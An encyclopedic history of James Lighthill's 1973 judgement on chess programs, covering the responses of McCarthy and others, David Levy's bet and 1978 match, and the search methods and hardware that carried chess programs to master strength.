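# The Lighthill report's 1973 judgement on chess programs and how it held up

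## What Lighthill wrote about chess programs

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research by the British applied mathematician James Lighthill. He wrote it in 1972 for the Science Research Council, then the main public funder of university science in Britain, which published it in 1973 with comments by four other scientists. Lighthill judged much of the field a disappointment, and the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. About a page of the report deals with chess. Lighthill wrote that the best chess programs played at the level of an experienced amateur and owed their success mainly to the human knowledge their programmers had put into them. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It is not obvious that this refuted any forecast of Lighthill's, although people often remember the chess page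 that way.

### The commission

By 1971 the Council was receiving a growing number of requests for AI money. Edinburgh, a key hub of the British work according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), was pressing for the American computer that most researchers in the United States used. The founders of its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception had also fallen out over the aims of their research. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on games in early computing, traces the decision to commission the report to that quarrel. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned it from Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluid dynamics.

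Flowers wanted an outsider, and Lighthill openly said he was one. In the introduction to his survey *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) promised only to describe how the subject looked "to a lay person after two months" of reading, letters and conversation. In Lighthill's papers, the historian Jon Agar found an expenses estimate for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also argues that the Council gave this "apparently independent" report a preliminary steer. That charge bears on Lighthill's view of what deserved support, but it matters less for his statements about chess, which can be checked against the programs themselves. Lighthill also had many people to ask, and the fifty-one he thanked by name include the AI researchers Donald Michie, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and the chess master David Levy, who had bet that no program would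 beat him by 1978.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or inferring chemical structures. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which he counted as part of biology and psychology. Category B, which he called both the "Bridge" between A and C and "Building Robots", included chess programs. He used "robot" for any automatic device that imitates human abilities without doing useful work in a person's place, so a program without a body could count as one. He found respectable if modest achievements in A and C. He judged B severely, and because B joined the other two, he doubted that AI was a single subject.

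### How a chess program of 1972 chose a move

A program starts from the position on the board and lists its legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own answers to those. These moves form a tree, and each layer, called a ply, is one move by one player. If every position has 35 legal moves, which is roughly typical for the middle of a game, there are 35 positions one ply ahead and 1,225 two plies ahead. Six plies ahead, after only three moves by each side, there are 35^6, or about 1.84 billion.

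A chess program that could follow every line to checkmate or a draw could play perfectly. Michie (1973) explained in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that programmers instead followed a suggestion made independently by Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The program looks ahead as far as is practical and gives each position at that limit an approximate value, using a formula called the evaluation function. One program of 1973 used a very simple function, with 100 points for a pawn and one point for each legal move. Others added features such as king safety, each with its own weight.

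The program then works backwards from the horizon by the minimax rule, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. If the program must choose between moves A and B, for example, the opponent might have two replies to A, worth +1 and +4 to the program, and two replies to B, worth −3 and +9. Each move is worth the lower of its two values, +1 for A and −3 for B, so the program plays A even though B could lead to +9. Michie remarked that this use of approximate values had worked in many game-playing programs, although nobody had formally justified it.

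Alpha-beta pruning saves labour without changing the answer. In the example, once the program knows that A guarantees +1 and has found the reply to B worth −3, it can ignore B's other reply. B is already worse than A, whatever else the opponent might do. How much this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always happens to try the best move first, a six-ply search has to score only

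35^3 + 35^3 − 1 = 85,749

final positions. One 35^3 comes from showing that the chosen move achieves at least its value, which takes a single good move at each of the program's three turns but every reply at the opponent's three. The other comes from showing that the program cannot do better, which takes every move of its own and a single good reply to each. The two sets have one position in common, hence the −1. With the worst ordering alpha-beta saves nothing, and real programs fell somewhere between.

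| Depth in plies | Final positions in the full tree | Fewest that alpha-beta must score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64,339,296,875 | 1,543,499 |

These numbers explain the design of the leading programs. In a working paper circulated with *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), a news release from the Association for Computing Machinery, the programmer Richard Cichelli put the trees of the best-known programs at fewer than 20,000 final positions. With about 35 moves in each position, that is enough to cover every line to four plies but not to five, even with perfect ordering. To see further, a program had to leave moves out. Most used a routine called a plausible-move generator to pick a handful of promising moves in each position, and never examined the rest. TECH, which James Gillogly wrote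 at Carnegie-Mellon University, was an exception. It scored as many as 500,000 final positions by material alone and spent less than 5% of its time on anything specific to chess.

### The argument of the chess passage

Lighthill suggested that looking at chess could help readers decide between two views of the future of machine intelligence. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one that exceeded human intelligence by the year 2000. He contrasted these "awe-inspiring" prospects with a sober view, which he said students of problem-solving programs generally held, that nobody could realistically expect a highly general system that learned or organised itself before the end of the century. He judged that existing programs succeeded when, and only when, their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge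 about the particular problem.

Lighthill gave two reasons for choosing chess. First, the number of possible positions is so large that a computer's speed need not decide the game, so a contest with a person tests whether speed can outweigh human pattern recognition, flexibility, capacity to learn and "emotional drive to win". Second, considerable resources had gone into chess programs, so a poor result could not be blamed on neglect. The big computer manufacturers had wanted a spectacular success against an able chess player to help sell their machines.

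Lighthill called the result of some twenty-five years' work discouraging. He wrote that the best programs played at "experienced amateur" standard, "characteristic of county club players in England", and that chess masters "beat them easily."

Lighthill thought it "more important" that progress had come "solely by heuristic methods". The programs sought to maximise an evaluation function over the next few moves, and people had built that function entirely from human knowledge and skill. Any success the programs had was therefore mainly a measure of how well people had built it. The computer's part was to look a few moves ahead quickly and find a line that scored well. Lighthill wrote that "the 'intelligence' contribution is human" and that the machine supplied "speed, reliability and biddability" (obedience). He added that programs that learn were "not considered applicable to computer chess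 at present".

Lighthill used "heuristic" in a narrower sense than is usual in AI, and this has caused confusion. The word usually covers any device that cuts down a search, but he meant a program that stores and uses a large amount of knowledge that people have gained in solving the kind of problem concerned. He reported that such methods were the only ones anybody had found effective, in chess and in problem solving generally. The common paraphrase that he doubted heuristic search would work is therefore close to the reverse of what he wrote. He did deny that the success of these methods did much for the grander hopes of AI, since the knowledge came from people.

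In its strongest form, this is a good argument. Chess is a small domain with exact rules, and it had attracted money and talent for a generation. If general machine intelligence were a decade or two away, one might expect some sign of it in chess programs. Instead, the programs relied on chess knowledge that people had written in by hand and that was useless for anything else. Lighthill could have said the same if these methods had produced programs twice as good. Michie, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, came close to granting that the knowledge came from people. He wrote that guiding a search by an evaluation function smuggles in what people know about the problem "through the back door", though he saw no reason to disdain that route.

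The weak part of Lighthill's argument is how he divided credit between the evaluation function and the search. He wrote that the programs' success measured "primarily" the human skill in the evaluation function, but he cited no experiment that separated the two. In the example above, the search keeps the program from choosing B, and a program that simply chose the best-looking position would lose. One could measure how much the search contributes by holding the evaluation function fixed and varying the depth. TECH, which combined almost no chess knowledge with a comparatively huge search tree, was already a step in that direction in 1971, but Lighthill did not mention it.

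Lighthill also made the evaluation function sound more sophisticated than it was, describing it as "complicated", with different weights on large numbers of features. The strongest program of the day was Chess 3.6, by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. They later called its evaluation function "primitive", in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces in *Chess (Program)*. The same function chose which moves to examine further up the tree. The program thus used human knowledge both to score positions and to decide what to examine, but Lighthill wrote only about the scoring. In his notes *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report* (June 1973), McCarthy held that the choice of what to examine mattered more. His view places the human contribution in a different part of the program but does not make it smaller.

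Lighthill's remark about learning was a fair description of chess, and he limited it with "at present". But in draughts, a simpler game, Arthur Samuel's program had, according to Michie, learned to play at the standard of a good county player, "far higher than that of Samuel himself". This counts against any suggestion that a machine can have only the skill its programmer put into it. Lighthill did not go that far, but readers could easily take him to mean it.

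### How strong the programs were

Lighthill's description of the playing level holds up well. In the United States, masters were rated 2200 and above, class C players between 1400 and 1599, and class D players between 1200 and 1399. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first program to play in tournaments against people. It won the class D trophy at an amateur event in Massachusetts. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program "to play a creditable amateur tournament game". Its rating in February 1967 was 1239, and over four tournaments that year it won three games, drew three and lost twelve.

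Other accounts rate it higher. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, "the level of a good high-school player". A ChessBase article, apparently about the same program, reports a best single-tournament performance of 1820 and an official rating that its writer believed was 1523. Ratings shift from event to event, especially after few games, which may explain much of the spread.

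Chess 3.6 and its forerunners won the first three United States computer championships, in 1970, 1971 and 1972, without losing a game. Their opponents were other programs, so these wins are little guide to their strength against people. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Slate and Atkin as saying that the program could make reasonable-looking moves most of the time and avoid losing pieces to threats one or two moves deep, which was enough "to play low class C chess".

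The Elo formula behind these ratings can quantify "easily". It gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where D is the difference in rating. Against a master rated 2200, a program rated 1400 should score 1/101 per game, or about one point in a hundred games. A program rated 1523 should score about two points in a hundred games, and one rated 1820, the best single performance on record for a program of that generation, about ten.

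If Lighthill misjudged the programs' level, he overrated them. An English player good enough to play for a county would normally have been well above class C, though "county club players" is a loose phrase and he may have meant weaker ones. McCarthy did not dispute the level. In his *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he accepted that computers played "only as well as good amateurs after 25 years", but denied that this had to be a disappointment.

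Some later readers credit Lighthill with more than he wrote. *A Checkered Past* says he correctly identified a stagnation that the scientists had missed, arguing that programs in 1973 were not significantly stronger than in 1963. That claim is doubtful, since Mac Hack was far better than anything before it. The case for stagnation is stronger between 1967 and 1972, because a program in low class C had hardly moved beyond Mac Hack's published ratings. But Lighthill was comparing twenty-five years of work with the hopes people had held for it, not the programs of one year with those of another.

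### What he forecast

Lighthill made forecasts in two places, but neither was about the strength of chess programs. Just before the chess passage, he reported that students of the field thought it unrealistic to expect "highly generalised systems" in the 20th century, meaning systems that could handle a large body of knowledge while learning or organising themselves. He attributed this conclusion to others but plainly shared it. After the chess passage, he called the evidence on highly specialised programs, which would include chess programs, "to some extent encouraging". He then wrote that a general-purpose program able to imitate human problem solving over a wide field "seems as remote as ever".

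The other forecast fills the report's closing pages, on "the next twenty-five years". Lighthill expected AI to split. Work on automation would join up with engineering and the industries that used it, work on the nervous system would join psychology and biology, and the bridge between them, category B, would lose prestige and then money. He called this view "broad-brush" and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. His period ran to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win, but those pages do not mention chess. The disappointment he foresaw was for robots "of the more generalised types", though chess programs arguably belonged to category B and so shared in its expected decline.

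Lighthill also discussed general-purpose machines when he defended the report in public. In June 1973 he debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory before an audience at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC broadcast the debate. The programme description is headed *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy (1974), who had argued against Lighthill, told the producer that the edited version was fair.

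The published text sets no limit on how strong chess programs could become and gives no date before which they would fail to beat a master. That he expected them to stall is an inference, though it has some support. His tone is gloomy. If a program's strength mainly reflects the human skill in its evaluation function, one might suppose that it can improve only as fast as people improve that function. Elsewhere in the report, writing about programs that prove theorems, he described the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth of possibilities, as "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

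The arithmetic of chess seems to support this, but it does not settle the matter. Even with perfectly ordered alpha-beta, each further ply multiplies the work by about 5.9 on average, the square root of 35. A computer ten times as fast gains little more than one ply, and one a thousand times as fast gains just under four. Lighthill did not make this calculation, and it leaves out how much better a program plays with each extra ply. Only experiment could show that, and programmers began to find out in 1973, when Slate and Atkin dropped their plausible-move generator and searched every move.

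## What AI researchers and David Levy expected

McCarthy, a professor at Stanford University, did not believe that better search alone would bring a program to master level. He accepted Lighthill's account of how well the programs played and shared some of the pessimism about the next few years, but he thought Lighthill's explanation was wrong.

### McCarthy's diagnosis

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy called Lighthill's emphasis on the evaluation function plausible and said the first writers of chess programs had made the same assumption. In *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report*, he named Turing, Shannon and Alex Bernstein, and wrote that the disappointing play of Bernstein's program had shown the assumption to be wrong. According to McCarthy, a program that erred had usually failed to examine the right line of play, and had less often misevaluated the position at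 the end of a line. Programmers had therefore focused on the routines that select moves, and many newer programs had simpler evaluation functions than the old ones.

As evidence from the games themselves, McCarthy noted that programs played best in phases such as the opening, where he thought the evaluation function mattered most. They failed where a player needs a "chess idea" to know which lines to examine, which the player then does to see whether the idea works. His example was a rook on the seventh rank working together with a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to becoming a queen. A strong player knows in general how the two pieces help each other and looks for moves that let them do so. McCarthy wanted a program to solve a simplified problem like this separately and then apply the result to the position on the board. The program would probably also have to split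 a position into subproblems and combine the answers, as he was sure a good Go program must. People would supply the chess ideas at first, and later the programs would generate their own.

McCarthy gave no counts of errors to support this diagnosis, and he complained that his own field did not collect them. He wrote that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the scores of computer games as though the programs were human players whose workings nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move. Still, the diagnosis is believable for programs that discarded most legal moves without examining them. It does not single out a remedy, though. McCarthy's review discusses only teaching a program to choose lines better, but a program that loses because it skips the right line could also be made to examine every line.

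He did not promise quick results. If programs could do no better than "experienced amateur" by 1978, he wrote, he would lose a £250 bet and be disappointed, "though not extremely surprised". He was gloomier in his notes of June 1973, where he called it "doubtful" that chess ideas would arrive in time to beat Levy. He also saw no way to set a date after which AI should be considered a disappointment if it had not solved the problem. This is reasonable for basic research, but it gives a funding council very little basis for a decision. Lighthill could fairly have asked what result, or lack of one, would count against the work.

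### Human knowledge as an object of study

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest of the four comments on Lighthill's survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He took Lighthill to be complaining that a program cannot be intelligent if a person supplied its heuristics, and called this "beside the point". He thought one aim of the research was to write down what people know about a problem in a form that a program can use to solve it. He argued that good heuristics depended on a deep understanding of the problem and were "by no means ad hoc tricks".

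Sutherland did not mention chess, but his argument applies to it. If he was right, Lighthill's observation that the knowledge in chess programs came from people is true but is not a damaging criticism. However, Sutherland also conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, which is close to what Lighthill had concluded about general-purpose machines.

Roger Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, clarified the two men's dispute in a short comment. He asked whether there are general principles for using heuristics that hold across many applications. If there are, work on chess may uncover them; otherwise, people learn mostly about chess from a chess program. He cited one such principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. It gives conditions under which a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance will still find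 the shortest route to its goal. Needham did not expect many more, and he broadly sided with Lighthill.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh, did mention chess. He grouped forming a strategy in master chess with proving a theorem and reading one's aunt's handwriting. He thought they all seemed to need the same general skill, the ability to integrate a wide range of knowledge "in a flash". If so, master chess would be an excellent test of general intelligence. A program could refute this claim by playing master chess without that skill.

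Michie, whose Edinburgh group had the most to lose, answered that problems such as chess were experiments for deriving and testing theories. He compared his laboratory's robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to learn aerodynamics. On this view, a chess program's strength matters less than the programming techniques people have to invent to write it, and researchers should choose their own problems. The argument is weakest in assuming that the experiments contributed to theory. McCarthy, who was on Michie's side, admitted in his *Outline of Debate Presentation* that they had not done so enough, "because most experimenters don't try".

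Michie also objected to how Lighthill had gathered opinions. He wrote that the leading American researchers, among them McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson, "were not in fact consulted", and that Lighthill listed them only because he had read their publications. Lighthill's wording is consistent with this, so the list is poor evidence that any particular person on it had advised him. Levy, who is also on it, would have been a natural source for the statement that chess masters beat the programs easily, but it is unclear whether the two men ever spoke.

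### Levy's bet

Levy had first bet on the question four years before Lighthill wrote. In August 1968, aged 23 and the reigning Scottish champion, he attended a conference at Michie's department in Edinburgh. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that he beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Michie took half of the bet.

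Levy was then earning £895 a year, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). A few weeks earlier, at another conference in the city, he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s. He attributed McCarthy's confidence to love of his science, and thought McCarthy did not realise "how much there is in chess". They shook hands on the bet without writing down the terms. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

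Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard of the bet about a year later and wanted to give the programs only five years to beat Levy. Levy said that this would be unfair to Papert, who then put £250 on ten years. In about 1971 Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote the chess program COKO, added another £250. In about 1974, around the time McCarthy had come to doubt that they would win, Michie raised his own share from £250 to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had helped to develop.

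Levy grew more confident too. In 1973 he wrote that he would win, and that he would still win if the period were ten years longer. In the same statement, quoted in part in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master before the end of the century. An electronic world champion, he wrote, "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". People often attribute to Lighthill this kind of forecast, that chess programs would stall until a specific date, but this one came from a chess master who knew the programs well. Levy was right about the ten extra years, since no program beat him in a match until Deep Thought did in December 1989. That match also disproved the rest of his forecast, because Levy was himself an International Master and lost all four games.

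### The match in Toronto

For most of the ten years Levy saw no point in a formal challenge. In a column for Creative Computing (1984) he rated the strongest programs of 1974 at just above 1600 on the American scale, some 600 points below a master. In 1975 he played twelve programs at once, and *David vs. 12 Goliaths* (Newborn, 1977) quotes the organiser's recollection that beforehand it "looked like a sure thing". Levy changed his mind when version 4.5 of Slate and Atkin's program began to do well, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

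The deciding match, planned for six games, began on 26 August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. The program ran on a large Control Data computer in Minneapolis. Levy prepared a style of play for it, which he later summed up as "do nothing — but do it very well" (The Spectator, 1989). Programs of the time could reliably calculate short tactical sequences but nothing beyond them. He checked each move for tricks within that range, kept the position quiet, and made moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records the moves of all five games played.

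| Game | White | Moves | Result | Score, Levy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levy | 64 | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Chess 4.7 | 37 | Levy won | 1½–½ |
| 3 | Levy | 42 | Levy won | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Chess 4.7 | 55 | Chess 4.7 won | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | Levy | 43 | Levy won | 3½–1½ |

The plan almost failed in game 1. Levy played so passively that the program could sacrifice a knight on move 12 to open his king's position. It came out of the exchanges with a rook and two pawns for a knight and a bishop. Levy held the draw with a lone bishop against two pawns, and said afterwards that he had very nearly lost.

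Game 2 went as he had intended. The program took a pawn on move 19, lost the right to castle a move later, and had to give up its queen for a rook on move 34. In game 3 he played White and used a set-up he knew well from the Sicilian Defence, his favourite opening as Black, with the benefit of an extra move. The players exchanged queens by move 20, and a passed pawn decided the ending.

Two points ahead, Levy opened game 4 with a risky pawn sacrifice to see how he would do in sharp tactical play. He said the program "just killed me", but the moves suggest a slower defeat. The queens came off on move 8 with the program a pawn ahead, and it won a long game without them rather than through an early attack on his king. Levy returned to quiet play in game 5 and finished a bishop ahead.

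Levy then had 3½ of a possible six points, and the sixth game was not played. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, which would require a sixth game that Levy won. Sources also differ on the program's version. The caption of the museum's photograph *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* (1978) gives the older number, but the headings of the game record and Levy's own account both give Chess 4.7. The mistake may have arisen because Chess 4.6 had won the computer world championship in the same city a year earlier, as Sports Illustrated reported in *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977).

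Levy scored 70% against the program, which corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. In the oral history he estimated his own rating at roughly 2510 on the American scale and the program's at least 200 points lower, but in 1984 he had estimated the program's at only about 1850. That would be a gap of 660 points, at which the program should have scored about a tenth of a point in five games. It scored one and a half. Five games are too few to establish a rating, and Levy lost one of them because of an experiment, but 1850 looks low. On either estimate, the program was well above the level that Lighthill had described six years before.

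McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not, and Levy said so in a February 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reproduces the letter. Levy had collected £1,000 of the £1,250 he had won. He had also given up his 1973 opinion, telling the magazine *Omni* in 1979 that a computer would in due course be a "really outstanding and terrifyingly good world champion".

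### What the disagreement was about

None of these people was as hopeful as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had been in the 1950s. In a November 1957 speech, printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In the same passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he admitted that successful heuristic programs were still very few and that the existing chess programs knew only the rudiments. He and Newell based their optimism on the belief that they had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems by heuristics, and that any large computer could apply it.

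When the ten years ran out in 1967, Mac Hack was losing most of its tournament games to amateurs. McCarthy said people made such predictions because they believed in general schemes such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which were supposed to handle any problem once someone supplied the facts. Lighthill named nobody, but he had this sort of record in mind when he advised readers to compare past predictions with performance.

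By 1973 McCarthy and Levy both doubted that existing methods would soon produce a master-strength program, and Lighthill's tone suggests that he did too. They gave different reasons. Lighthill thought the programs contributed little beyond following instructions quickly, while McCarthy thought that nobody yet knew how to represent a chess idea in a program. Levy thought that chess was harder than AI researchers supposed.

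Lighthill and McCarthy also drew opposite conclusions about funding from much the same facts. Lighthill saw slow progress in a game that had attracted so much effort as a reason to doubt the whole bridge category. McCarthy thought it showed how much there was left to learn. He liked Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the drosophila of AI, the fruit fly that geneticists experiment on, and he asked whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants". Levy's bet could not settle the disagreement, because it concerned only whether a program would win, and Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed about what people would learn from writing one.

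McCarthy made this distinction himself in a letter he sent with his cheque. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. He added that he was sorry all the real progress had come from brute force, in programs that examined enormous numbers of positions with very little understanding of them.

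## How programs reached master strength

By 1973 Slate and Atkin no longer trusted Chess 3.6, although it had never lost a championship game. They expected its luck to end in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders", as the Chessprogramming wiki quotes them, and its code was so tangled that they had trouble finding the evaluation function. They wrote a new program, Chess 4.0. Prompted by a suggestion from Peter Frey, they also switched from selective search to full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Full-width search examines every legal move down to a set depth unless alpha-beta pruning rules it out.

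### The case for examining every move

McCarthy had wanted to teach programs which lines to examine, but a selective program goes wrong whenever its plausible-move generator drops a move that matters. The risk grows as the program looks further ahead, because a longer line needs more good moves. Suppose the generator keeps the right move 95% of the time and a winning line needs three good moves from the program. The generator keeps all three only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time, so the program misses about one such line in seven. A full-width program, such as Slate and Atkin's, examines every line to a given depth. It cannot make this mistake within that depth, although it searches less deeply for the same work.

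The new program did better against people, but its early results were not enough to be sure that full-width search was the better method. In January 1974 it scored 4½ out of 6 in a tournament with fifty human players at Northwestern, for a performance rating of 1736 (Wall, 2020, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*). Its predecessor had played at a low class C level, some 300 points lower. But six games are a small sample, and Slate and Atkin had changed almost everything else in the program too. They had put its chess judgements into a separate module that they could easily revise, and had added a library of 5,000 opening positions. At the first computer world championship, later in 1974, Chess 4.0 lost to Chaos, which used selective search.

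Stronger evidence came as the program moved to faster Control Data computers. In 1976 Chess 4.5 won the class B section of a human tournament with a performance rating of about 1950. By the time Chess 4.7 met Levy in 1978, it had a rating of about 2030 from 31 tournament games, which also suggests that Levy's later estimate of 1850 was too low. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the program passed 2000, the threshold of the "expert" class, in 1979. Whichever date is used, the program had gained about 600 points on Chess 3.6 in six or seven years.

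### How programs could afford more depth

Each extra ply took about 5.9 times as much work even with perfect pruning, so programmers looked for ways to waste less of the search.

Programs wasted some of their search by stopping it in the middle of an exchange. If the last move a program examines is its queen taking a defended pawn, it scores the position as a pawn ahead, although it will lose the queen on the next move. A quiescence search avoids this by continuing past the usual depth limit with captures only. At each turn a player may capture something or leave the position as it stands, and the program applies its evaluation function once the captures have ended. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of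 positions by two to four, whereas four more plies of ordinary search can multiply it by a thousand.

This does not prevent every error at the horizon. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) gives a position in which a program is bound to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. A program searching eight plies ahead might sacrifice four pawns and still count the queen as safe, because the capture now falls just beyond its search depth.

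In iterative deepening, the program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. The whole series often takes less time than a single search to the same depth, because each round shows which moves to try first in the next, and alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the best move comes first. The repeated searches add little work. If each search is 5.9 times as large as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only 1/5.9 + 1/5.9² + ..., or about 20%, to the last. Marsland measured an average increase of only 5%. The program also always has a move ready when its time is up.

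To do this, the program stores earlier results in a hash table. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the table records each position's value, the depth of the search behind that value, and the best move. When the position comes up again, the program can use the stored value if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise it tries the stored move first. Most programs find entries quickly with a method that Zobrist proposed in 1970. The program holds a random number for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, 768 in all. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board by "exclusive or", an operation that cancels itself when repeated with the same number. After an ordinary move, it therefore applies only two numbers, one for the square the piece left and one for the square it reached.

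Hash tables store the results of positions already searched so that the program can reuse them. In endgames, where few pieces can move and positions often recur, they commonly cut the search time to a fifth. Marsland describes an ending with locked pawns, the sort of position in which a person would need a plan. The program Cray Blitz solved it by reusing stored results. It found the correct king move at a depth of 18 plies and worked out the full line at 33 plies, after about 65 seconds and four million positions.

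Most of the ideas behind the first master-strength programs were already in print when Lighthill wrote in 1973. Shannon and Turing had both written that a program should evaluate only quiet positions, Mac Hack had a table of positions, and a programmer named Scott had reported in 1969 on repeating a search to increasing depths. Programmers still had to combine these ideas well and run the resulting programs on much faster machines.

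### Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built their own faster machine, Belle, with circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. An ordinary computer needs many instructions to list the legal moves in a position, while a purpose-built circuit can examine many squares at once. By 1980 Belle examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and it cost $17,000. A book cited in Steelman's forum post *Question about Program called Belle* gives 110,000 positions a second. Either speed allowed a full-width search of about eight plies. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Thompson and Condon (1988) name speed as the advantage of the hardware.

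Belle tied with Chaos at the 1980 world championship and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search "more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge". Belle's results against people are better evidence than a playoff between two programs that had just finished level. In 1983 it passed the master threshold of 2200, and Thompson and Condon collected a $5,000 prize that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had endowed for the first program to do so. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* credit Cray Blitz with the first master rating, in 1981. The sources may disagree because one counts the result of a single event and the other an established rating.

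Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, began as a selective program. Its programmers found that the time they saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and they stopped when a faster computer made that possible. Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983. A year later it lost all four games of a match to Levy, although Hsu thinks the two were about equally strong. Levy had prepared for the weaknesses typical of programs, as he had in 1978, and Cray Blitz evidently still had them despite its master's rating.

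Hitech, from Carnegie Mellon University, generated its moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board. It won the North American computer championship in 1985, and in 1988 it won a match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker, a former United States champion then in his seventies. Hitech examined about 120,000 positions a second, no more than the museum's figure for Belle. The win over Denker suggests that Hitech was much stronger than Belle, and if so, speed does not explain the difference.

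A group of graduate students at the same university built Deep Thought. One of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, fitted a move generator based on Belle's onto a single chip. In tests, it ran ten times as fast as Hitech's 64 chips. The group's first machine, ChipTest, used at most about $1,000 worth of parts, many of them scavenged from other projects. Its successor, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second.

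In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, the chess computer Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, once a contender for the world title. It won five other games, drew one and lost one, and shared first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against International Masters. Its rating of 2552 placed it in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

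| Program | Hardware | Positions per second | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.0 | Control Data computer | — | 1736 over six games, 1974 |
| Chess 4.7 | Control Data Cyber 176 | — | Rated about 2030, 1978 |
| Belle | Custom circuits | 110,000–160,000 | Passed 2200, 1983 |
| Cray Blitz | Cray supercomputer | 100,000 | Lost 0–4 to Levy, 1984 |
| Hitech | 64 custom chips | 120,000 | Beat Denker in a match, 1988 |
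| Deep Thought | Two custom processors | 750,000 | Rated 2552, 1990 |

In October 1989, Kasparov played two exhibition games in New York against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought. He won both easily, although the machine examined more than two million positions a second. In December, Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0.

### What an extra ply was worth

Thompson measured the value of depth by playing Belle against copies of itself that differed only in how far they looked ahead, so any difference in the results came from depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two of these experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played twenty games against the version one ply deeper, and the deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points. In the second, published in 1983, six versions from four to nine plies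 each played twenty games against every other version, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

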